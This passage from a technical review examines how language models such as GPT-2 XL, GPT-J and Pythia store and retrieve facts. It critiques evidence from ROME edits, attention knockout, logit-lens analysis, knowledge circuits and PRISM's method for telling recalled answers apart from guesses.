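An experiment on GPT-2 small makes this more convincing. Using the indirect object identification task, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in one MLP layer that encodes the order of the names. Changing the activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, compared with 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect through W. Replacing the layer's whole key slightly strengthened the preference. They could also find a direction with a larger effect after replacing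 the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything during training.

Such searches don't always mislead. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that kept nearly all its effect in the equivalent tests. Researchers can therefore check whether a result depends on a dormant pathway, but the intervention's success alone doesn't show whether it does.

### Random locations and optimal edits

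Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether edits at a supposedly special location work better than equally well-made edits elsewhere. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, not factual recall in GPT-2, but their results bear on whether a successful edit shows where a model stores something.

The study began with an earlier method that uses probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect. A researcher could easily have concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

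Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the heads the probes had selected, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. The selected heads had done better earlier because the method's way of calculating its vectors suited them.

Editing fewer heads didn't make success better evidence of location. When 24 randomly chosen heads were edited one at a time, five of them each matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five had scored well on the probes. The other 19 did less well, so location still mattered. But when editing any one of several unrelated locations gives full control over a behavior, a successful edit can't show which location normally produces it.

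ROME's layer sweep raises the same doubt. It compares layers using only one editing method, and layer 18 might do best because it suits that method. The results from Alpaca's attention heads don't show that this is true of GPT-2 XL, but fine-tuning works best at different layers than ROME does, which suggests that the method matters there too.

### What the edit changes

Niu and colleagues question whether the edited item is a fact. They criticize the knowledge neuron thesis, the idea that language models recall facts from MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. They found that the methods used to support this thesis also work on grammar. For example, they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit had no effect on sentences about pilots, so it had changed only what followed one particular subject, not a rule of grammar.

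Edits to facts were similarly narrow. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". On three relations, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded 96.37% to 99.82% of the time on the original prompts, but Niu and colleagues report much lower scores for synonyms and reversed sentences.

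They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge. The failures don't require such a strong conclusion. ROME computes its key from the subject's name, so an edit for "toothache" wouldn't be expected to affect "tooth pain" if their keys differ. The model may also store a fact separately in each direction, from subject to object and from object to subject, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. In both cases, the edited layer could have held one of several copies, so a successful edit shows at most where the model stores one way of expressing a fact.

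### Edits of facts the model did not know

Using a successful edit to infer where a fact was stored assumes that the model had stored the fact in the first place, which is often doubtful for GPT-2 XL. ROME doesn't use the true object in its calculation, so a researcher could run the same steps on the name of an invented building.

Meng and colleagues selected known facts for causal tracing, but they describe no such selection for the edits. Before editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the false object in 22.2% of the CounterFact records (about 1,670 of 7,500), so the test set was not restricted to known facts, for which the true object would be the model's first choice. The main MEMIT experiment was not restricted to known facts either, since unedited GPT-J preferred the false object in 15.2% of 10,000 records.

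The share of unknown facts was probably much higher, because this pairwise comparison is lenient. If GPT-2 XL can complete only about 5.5% of CounterFact, as Saynova and colleagues' count suggests, it knew roughly 410 of the 7,500 test records. ROME's paraphrase score was 96.4%, and even if all its failures were on unknown facts, its score on those facts would still be about 96.2%. ROME's success therefore can't depend on the model having known the original fact.

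The zsRE results, where the new object is the true answer, are more direct evidence. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for 22.2% of the statements before editing and 99.8% afterwards, so at least 77.6% of the edits inserted an answer that the model had not given before. The model may have already stored some of these facts without being able to state them, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain in such a small model.

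Results for GPT-J show no sign that edits work better on facts the model already knows, though the comparison is rough. Hase and colleagues edited only facts that the model completed correctly, and ROME's average rewrite score at its usual layer was 99%. Meng and colleagues edited 2,000 records without this selection, and the new object ended up 99.4 percentage points more probable than the true one on average. The small gap means little because the scores are defined differently, and Hase and colleagues adjusted their settings to keep rewrite scores from exceeding 99%. In newer models, Yang and colleagues edited only questions that the models had answered wrongly, and ROME also scored well on the usual test.

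A better experiment would divide one test set into known and unknown facts and repeat the layer sweep for each. If the peak at layer 18 reflects storage, it should be weaker or absent for facts that GPT-2 XL never learned, but if it is the same for both groups, it reflects how the network processes names. Unless Meng and colleagues selected known facts for their original sweep, GPT-2 XL probably could not complete most of the facts they used, which favors the name-processing explanation.

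### What an edit does establish

A successful ROME edit shows that a middle MLP layer can hold an association between a subject and an object, and that the rest of the model can use it. Meng and colleagues sometimes describe their result as showing that these layers "can store factual associations". This claim is about what the layers can do, and their experiments support it well.

The edits also show that later layers can take information about the object from the subject's position, since ROME changes one layer's response to the subject's name and the new object then appears after differently worded prompts. The keys in that layer must distinguish reasonably well between similar names, because most neighboring subjects keep their answers.

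An edited model sometimes combines the inserted association with others it learned in training. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included "the stunning Loch Lomond". The edit didn't mention the lake, so the model must have connected Scotland with it using weights that ROME had not written. This doesn't happen reliably. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time, but to related facts only about 50%. One test of related facts changed a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, then asked which city he had studied in.

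## How does the model extract the answer from the subject?

If middle layers retrieve several facts about the Space Needle at the last token of its name, as Meng and colleagues proposed, later layers still have to select the right one and bring it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and describe three steps:

- In subject enrichment, MLP layers in the lower part of the network add information about the subject at the last subject token.
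- In relation propagation, attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
- In attribute extraction, attention heads in higher layers read the requested attribute from the subject's position.

Later studies found similar parts in other models, but they disagree about what the heads carry and how the model selects the answer.

Geva and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The 1,209 is probably a sample size, because they describe the prompts as a random sample and because GPT-J, the more accurate model, should have a clearly higher number if these were all the facts each model could complete. GPT-2 XL may therefore be able to complete more of CounterFact than the 5.5% these prompts represent.

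### Blocking attention

Information can only reach the last token through attention, so Geva and colleagues cut individual attention paths and measured how much the answer's probability fell, a method they call attention knockout. Before a head converts its match scores into weights, they set the score between two chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. If a head at "downtown" puts weights of 0.5 on "Needle", 0.3 on "in" and 0.2 on "downtown", blocking "Needle" changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the head also reads more from the other positions.

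Unlike causal tracing, attention knockout doesn't need noisy embeddings. It tests where information travels, while tracing tests which states can restore the answer.

All heads were blocked in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and in five at a time in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

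Of the tokens in the subject's name, the last matters most. When the prompt's last token in GPT-2 XL could attend to only one subject token, the model usually still made the same prediction if that token was the subject's last. With any other subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

Part of the 60% fall is unrelated to factual recall, because blocking the first token of a prompt lowers the probability considerably whatever that token is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks remained in both models, so the order of the two steps is more certain than the size of the effects.

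Knockout can also miss information that reaches the last token indirectly. If a word such as "in" already carries information about the Space Needle from a lower layer, the last token can get it from there even when a researcher blocks its attention to "Needle". Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### What the subject's position contains

To find out what the last token reads from the subject, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes a hidden state h from any layer and applies the step that normally converts the final state into a score for each word:

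scores = E h

Here E is the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the state contains. The method is less reliable in the lower layers, whose states may not yet be in the form the last step requires.

At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". The state for Sukarno seems to contain a general association with Southeast Asia as well as facts about him.

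Geva and colleagues measured this with an attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject. After they removed common words and very short tokens, subjects had an average of about 1,150 matching tokens, or 2.3% of the vocabulary. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information comes from the layers.

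Geva and colleagues then set the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. These MLP layers are earlier than the ones Meng and colleagues emphasized, and Geva and colleagues conclude that early MLP layers store facts too.

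The attributes rate can't establish this, because it counts related words whether or not they are true of the subject. "Bangkok" would count for Sukarno if any of the paragraphs mentioned it. In examples that Geva and colleagues picked by hand, early MLP layers mostly add words for the subject's category. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer", and for the rocket company United Launch Alliance, layer 1 promotes "jet", "flights" and "aircraft". Enrichment may therefore begin with the subject's category, and individual facts may come later or not at all.

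It is also unclear how MLP neurons produce this information. The *Fact Finding* project (2023) tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron in Pythia-2.8B but did not succeed.

### How attention heads extract the answer

To measure attribute extraction, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer at the last token. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer.

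| Output examined | Positions that the last token cannot attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention | Subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | Everything except the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | Everything except the last subject token and the last prompt token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP | None | 31.3% | 41.0% |

In both models, attention produces the answer more often than the MLP layers do, but it does so much less often when the last token can't attend to the subject. Even then, attention in GPT-2 XL produces the answer for 30.2% of prompts. Some information about the subject may have reached the relation words earlier, or the relation alone may suggest a common answer that happens to be correct. Saynova and colleagues later repeated the knockout tests separately for different types of answer.

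The attention heads do more than copy the top word from the subject's position. When the heads extract the answer, the logit lens ranks it about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, but first in the attention output. A few very low rankings could account for much of this average. The subject's state may also contain the answer in a form that the heads can convert but the logit lens can't show.

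Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's state, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the other tokens' states had less effect.

The heads' own weights contain some of the associations. Each head has a matrix W_VO that determines what it writes when it attends to a given vector. Multiplying this matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens:

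G = Eᵀ W_VO E

(This formula treats tokens as columns of E.) In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's table had the answer among the top ten matches for a token in the subject's name. These associations were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Geva and colleagues therefore argue that attention layers store facts, contrary to the usual view that only MLP layers do.

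But several of their examples are cues that would support a good guess. One head that produces the answer for many prompts links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "oglu" to "Turkish". For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the head that gives "Amsterdam" gets it from the token "van", and would presumably give the same answer for other people with "van" in their names. An extraction event therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 XL remembered anything about the person.

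### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues argue that the last token uses the relation as a query to select one attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, propose that the model mostly doesn't need this selection. In Pythia-2.8B, some components promote facts about the subject and others promote possible answers to the relation. The correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it.

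They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They required the correct answer to be among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually first. Charles Darwin is one of the subjects for "is a professor at the university of", although he was never a professor, so at least one prompt tests an association rather than a fact.

Their method, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the final state is the sum of every layer's output, so apart from a rescaling, each component adds its own amount to every token's logit. A head's output is also a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

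Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by how much of their contribution to the correct answer comes from the subject relative to the relation. Subject heads get more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject, and mixed heads fall in between. They acknowledge that the cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary.

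The invented logits below show how the components can combine for the Colosseum prompt. For simplicity, the example has only three possible answers.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The totals give Italy a probability of 73%, compared with 16% for Rome and 11% for Spain, even though no component ranks Italy first. The subject heads and mixed heads favor Rome, while the relation heads and MLP layers favor Spain. Spain would narrowly rank first without the subject heads, and Rome would rank first without the relation heads and MLP layers. In the real model, some heads favor the correct answer on their own.

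Subject heads promote even facts that don't answer the prompt, as expected if contributions add up this way. In Pythia-2.8B, one head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Another sports head produces "fight" for the Colosseum. Some of the subject heads' mistakes look like regional associations. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a head that usually extracts countries ranks "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish".

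Relation heads and the MLP layers at the last token promote many sports or many countries, in much the same proportions whatever the subject. After leaving out some components that suppress the answer, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers. So more than half comes from relation heads and MLP layers, which help the model name a country but don't help it choose Italy over Spain.

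The importance of each part also varies widely between relations. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss by 710% for the country of a landmark, but by 11% for the main nutrient in a food. These figures may depend heavily on the choice of examples, because only 106 prompts were divided among ten relations.

Chughtai and colleagues did find a few heads that, as Geva and colleagues proposed, attend more to the subject when the relation matches what they extract. All of these heads extract facts about countries. Both accounts can therefore be partly right, but this kind of selection seems uncommon in Pythia-2.8B.

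The same three types of head appeared in smaller checks, covering two relations, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-6.9B, however, some relation heads promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, these heads' outputs no longer differed between athletes. The heads had therefore been getting information about the athlete through the relation's tokens, an indirect route of the kind that attention knockout can miss.

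The idea that a head can extract a fact with a fixed matrix also fits work on linear relation decoding. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tested whether one linear map for each relation can turn a subject's state s into the state for the object, o:

o ≈ W s + b

Each map uses the same W and b for every subject, so the map for "is in the country of" should turn the Colosseum into Italy and the Eiffel Tower into France. This approach worked for some relations but not others. Chughtai and colleagues see their subject heads as examples of such maps already inside the model, so researchers don't have to fit them.

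### Does attention carry the answer or the subject?

Attention could also carry only the subject's name to the last token, where the model would then look up the answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) argue for this order in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They compare the process to a function, get_capital(X), where attention supplies the country X and an MLP layer computes the capital.

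The main experiment used GPT-2 small and 225 prompts about 15 countries, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". At the last token, the logit lens first shows the country's name, at layer 9, and the capital becomes more probable than the country only at layer 10. Two heads, one in each of these layers, attend strongly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points toward the country's name.

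To study the MLP in layer 10, Lv and colleagues approximated its output m as a combination of the vectors already in the stream, plus a constant vector b:

m ≈ b + Σ wₕaₕ + wᵣr

Here aₕ is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the state before that layer, and the weights w are fitted to the data. In the plane defined by the vectors for "France" and "Paris", b points close to the direction from the country to the capital, with an average cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that adding b applies the function.

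This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random direction in a plane would match that closely about one time in ten, and the match doesn't cover the rest of b, which lies outside the plane. The similarity for the full MLP output was only 0.361. The fitted vector b is also the same for every country, so it can push the stream from countries toward capitals in general but can't select Paris for France and Rome for Italy. That choice has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the head in layer 9, since Lv and colleagues found that its weights already turn some countries into their capitals.

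They repeated the capitals test in larger models. The constant vector also pointed from country to capital in GPT-2 medium (0.661), GPT-2 large (0.821) and Llama 2 7B (0.88 and 0.77 in two layers). On one prompt in OPT-1.3B, an MLP layer instead moved the stream from "England" toward "not", as in "the capital of England is not", with a similarity of 0.778, compared with 0.1 toward "London". The only other relation they tested was which company developed a product. In GPT-2 small, the layer 9 head was inactive for that relation, while the layer 10 head was active for both.

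Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer of GPT-2 small makes correct answers less likely. Many of its heads attend to the first token and add common words such as "the" and "and", and its MLP pushes the residual stream toward frequent words. Counteracting both effects raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. A low probability in GPT-2 can therefore partly reflect the last layer's push toward common words, even if earlier layers favored the right answer more strongly.

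Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, disagree with this account of what attention carries. When GPT-2 medium completes "The official language of France is", the probability of "France" at the last token stays close to zero in every layer. A head in layer 14 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Yao and colleagues conclude that the head extracts the answer, as Geva and colleagues proposed, rather than passing on the country's name.

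The model's size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Lv and colleagues saw the country's name appear before the capital in GPT-2 medium too. The relation may matter more. The word "French" is closely related to the word "France", while "Paris" isn't, so the network may handle the two relations differently.

### Circuits for whole relations

Yao and colleagues also tried to isolate the whole network of components that handles a relation. They treated each head and MLP layer as a node in a graph, and each path by which one component's output reaches another as an edge. They removed edges one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer o:

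S(e) = log P(o) − log P without e(o)

They left out edges that scored below a threshold. The remaining edges, usually less than 10% of the original graph, formed a knowledge circuit. They built each circuit from facts that GPT-2 medium knew, then tested it without the rest of the model on other facts about the same relation. A test counted as a success if the correct answer was among the top ten tokens, which is more lenient than ordinary accuracy.

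| Relation | Building facts, full model | Building facts, circuit | New facts, full model | New facts, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of 14 relations | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

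Random circuits of the same size scored zero, which shows that the selected edges matter. But the full model failed on every new capital even by this lenient measure, so we can't tell whether the capitals circuit generalizes.

For some relations, the circuit did better on new facts than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components interfere with knowledge the model has. The circuit may instead just promote common answers of the right type. If it put the most widely spoken languages in the top ten for every country, it would score well without recalling anything about the country. For the color of a fruit's inside, though, the circuit scored only 0.13, compared with 0.93 for the full model.

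The circuits give some evidence that heads read what the subject's position contains. After Yao and colleagues used ROME to insert "Intel" as the maker of a product, a head that had copied "controller" from the product's name produced "Intel" instead. In an unedited model prompted for the currency of Malaysia, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up in the stream by layer 15, but a similar head extracted "Malaysian", which led to a wrong answer.

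Yao and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with TinyLlama, a small model based on the Llama design. In GPT-2, the correct answer rose gradually in the ranking over many layers, while in TinyLlama it rose sharply within a few. They suggest that the difference may relate to how much knowledge the models can hold, but they did not test this.

### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

Another way to study extraction is to put a false answer in the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model can answer "Warsaw" from its weights or copy "London" from the prompt. The paper pairs 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tests Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes.

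The models gave the stored answer more often when the country appeared often in the Pile, the training text for Pythia. They also copied a false city less often when that city was common in the Pile. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave stored answers more often, starting with the most common countries. Frequency had the same effect in the GPT-2 models, though Yu and colleagues had to use the Pile as a stand-in for GPT-2's training text.

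They then used each head's contribution to the two cities' logits to find heads that favored one answer. In Pythia-1.4B, head 7 in layer 15 consistently favored the stored capital. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, the model copied the false city in 88% of all prompts and gave the stored capital in only 4%.

This shows that one head can control the outcome, but not that it normally determines which of the two answers the model gives. A negative multiplier makes the head work against the stored answer, which is a stronger change than removing the head. Yu and colleagues also found that the head specifically promotes geographic information, so it may matter only for geographic facts. Making the model prefer the stored answer was harder.

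Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied similar conflicts in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They also found that changing attention at a few positions could shift the balance between the two answers.

### How widely the findings apply

The evidence for each part of these accounts comes from different models and kinds of facts.

| Finding | Models | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| The relation reaches the last token before the subject | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | About 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model |
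| Early MLP layers enrich the subject | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | The same prompts |
| Subject, relation and mixed heads add up | Pythia-2.8B, with checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B | Ten relations, but two in the checks |
| An MLP layer turns the subject's name into the answer | GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 2 7B | Mostly capitals |
| One head can switch between stored and copied answers | Pythia-1.4B | Capitals |

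The most widely supported finding is that attention heads in the upper half of the network move information from the subject to the last token. Studies using different methods have found this, and it appears in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2. The information seems to be the answer itself, several possible answers or only the subject's name, depending on the model and the relation.

The evidence for early enrichment is narrower, coming mainly from two models that share a vocabulary and were tested on the same dataset, with a measure that counts any word related to the subject. A state that contains only "Italian" and "runner" could score well for Pietro Mennea, and a head could extract "Italy" from it. The model would then complete all three steps without having stored where he was born.

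## Are GPT-2's correct answers recalled or guessed?

A correct answer doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL recalled a fact or guessed it from a cue such as an Italian-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues tried to separate these cases, then repeated the tracing and knockout experiments on each. Of 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, only 478 (40%) concern a fairly well-known subject and contain no cue their tests could detect. The peak in the middle MLP layers appeared clearly only for facts the model had probably memorized.

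### Cues in the name and in the wording

Researchers knew that a language model could guess a correct answer from a name before anyone traced facts in GPT-2. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes a person in a quiz who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French, but then says Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The person scores 50%, but the second answer suggests that the first was also a guess based on the name. BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

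Poerner and colleagues measured how much names help by removing questions from LAMA in two steps. They first dropped questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the manufacturer of the Fiat Multipla, and the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. They then dropped questions about people whose first or last name BERT associates with the right answer. This removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language, and the score fell to 20.2%.

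Poerner and colleagues also gave BERT a vector representing the person or thing in place of the name. This version couldn't use the spelling, yet its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which makes it less likely that the remaining questions are simply harder.

The wording of the prompt can also suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made every answer within a relation equally common. The five most common answers to each relation were correct for only 7.78% of the questions on average, but BERT gave its five most common predictions for 52.18% of them. Its accuracy was 16.47%, compared with 30.36% on LAMA.

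Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving only a prompt such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the prompts included the subjects. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt's wording supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

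This also explains why some badly worded prompts do well. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, the prompt "used to work in" scored 11.01%, while "was born in" scored 40.25%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but the answers it makes more likely happen to match the common answers in the dataset.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites another reason to doubt BERT's knowledge, the hypothesis that BERT picks whichever word of the right type is most similar to the subject. All these results concern masked models, so they don't measure how often GPT-2 guesses. Saynova and colleagues adapted the tests for names and wording to autoregressive models.

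### Sorting prompts into four cases

Their method, called PRISM, builds a separate dataset for each model, because a fact that one model remembers may be a guess for another. It sorts prompts into four cases:

- In generic text, the next word isn't a fact at all.
- In guesswork, the model gives an answer of the right type but doesn't keep to it when the wording changes.
- A heuristic answer is stable, but it comes from a surface cue.
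- In exact recall, the model has memorized the fact and retrieves it.

Three tests separate recalled answers from guesses. The first checks whether the answer has the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, which excludes words like "the" and "with". The second checks whether the answer is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The third checks whether the answer could come from a cue, by combining three filters with an estimate of whether the model has memorized the fact.

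One filter checks for overlap between the answer and the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL gives "Hell" as the origin of the invented Olre Hellspirit. The name filter prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same with "city", and flags the original answer if it is among the top ten continuations. The prompt filter replaces the subject with a pronoun, so "Tokyo is the capital city of" becomes "It is the capital city of". If the original answer is still in the top ten, the wording alone may have suggested it.

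To estimate whether the model has memorized a fact, Saynova and colleagues use a popularity score based on views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. They treat a score below 1,000 as a sign that the model probably hasn't memorized the fact.

The prompts for generic text are Wikipedia sentences that begin with the subject of the article, cut off before an ordinary lowercase word. The prompts for guesswork use real but obscure subjects from LAMA, and include only answers that appeared in the top three for just one paraphrase, whether or not they were correct.

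To collect heuristic answers, they generated names of people, towns, bands and companies, and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. The model can't have memorized a fact about something that doesn't exist, so a stable answer must come from something else. They kept stable answers for which the filters found exactly one kind of cue. For exact recall, they required a popular subject and an answer that was stable, correct and free of any detected cue.

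| Case | Prompt | GPT-2 XL's answer | Correct answer | Paraphrases with this answer | Popularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | singles | – | – |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | Berlin | 1 | 215 |
| Heuristic answer (name) | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | None | 6 | 0 |
| Heuristic answer (wording) | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada | None | 5 | 0 |
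| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Singapore | 7 | 1,418 |
| Exact recall | Shibuya-kei, that was created in | Japan | Japan | 8 | 5,933 |

Consistent answers can't establish that a model knows a fact. Serok Nuvrome doesn't exist, yet GPT-2 XL had "Ukraine" among its top three answers for six of the seven prompts about his citizenship. Someone who tested only whether answers agreed across paraphrases would conclude that the model knew his nationality.

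The rule of five paraphrases is also stricter for some relations than for others. Birthplace has only five wordings, so the answer has to appear in all of them, while country of origin has 16.

The datasets cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation and "capital of". Several prompts usually share one fact, so the table gives the number of prompts and the number of facts.

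| Case | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 1,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
| Guesswork | 3,282 (3,181 facts) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Heuristic answers | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
| Exact recall | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |

GPT-2 XL knows more than these 191 facts, even within these relations. Saynova and colleagues set strict thresholds to get clean examples, and left out many prompts that didn't clearly fit any case. Still, they applied nearly the same rules to each model, and about three times as many facts met them for Llama 2 7B.

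### What is in the CounterFact sample

Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for cues and subject popularity. They flagged the answers to 510 prompts as possibly heuristic, 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. About 365 prompts had subjects with a popularity score of 1,000 or less, which makes exact recall unlikely. Of these, 172 were also among the 510 flagged for cues.

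| Popularity score | Cue detected | No cue detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or less | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

These counts leave out 28 prompts, presumably because they had no popularity score. The 478 prompts in the last column are the best candidates for exact recall, but GPT-2 may have guessed some of the answers. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't test whether the answers were stable.

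It is also uncertain whether the model guessed its answers to the 510 prompts. Saynova and colleagues call these prompts "likely to rely on heuristics", but elsewhere say more cautiously that they "may correspond" to heuristic answers. The filters detect whether a cue was available, but can't show whether the model used it. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could be used on. (Saynova and colleagues give this share as 92.5%, but their counts give 85%.) One of the flagged answers is that Giuseppe Angeli is a citizen of Italy. GPT-2 XL might have learned this fact and also been able to guess it from his name, since people with Italian names usually do come from Italy. A filter that accepts any of the top ten countries will therefore flag many facts that the model knows.

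It is easier to judge 22 of the 1,209 prompts, where adding noise to the subject made the correct answer more likely. The model can't have needed the subject to answer these. The filters had flagged 18 of them for their wording. One pattern describes the language spoken somewhere as "a mixture of", and the answer is "English" or "German". In another, the answer is the subject's religion, which is always "Islam".

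For another 37 prompts, noise reduced the answer's probability by less than 40%. Some of these prompts give the answer away, such as one that ends with "the sport of ice", where the next word is "hockey". Across all 1,209 prompts, noise also tended to reduce the probability by a smaller percentage when the filters had found a cue in the wording (rank correlation −0.41).

Eight prompts contain the word "not" and state the opposite of the fact. For example, one prompt says that a medical association's expertise is "not in the field of", and GPT-2 XL completes it with "medicine". CounterFact counts this as correct because the expected word appears. The model added these negations when it continued the original templates.

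### Tracing and knockout for each case

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each case in GPT-2 XL, with the same settings as the original study. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect of the noise:

normalized IE = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / |P_clean − P_corrupted|

They also capped the result between −1 and 1. Suppose noise lowers the probability of one answer from 60% to 10%, and restoring a state raises it to 35%. For another answer, the probability falls from 4% to 2% and then rises to 3%. The raw effects are 25 points and 1 point, but the normalized effect is 0.5 in both cases, so an answer with a high initial probability doesn't count for more than one with a low initial probability.

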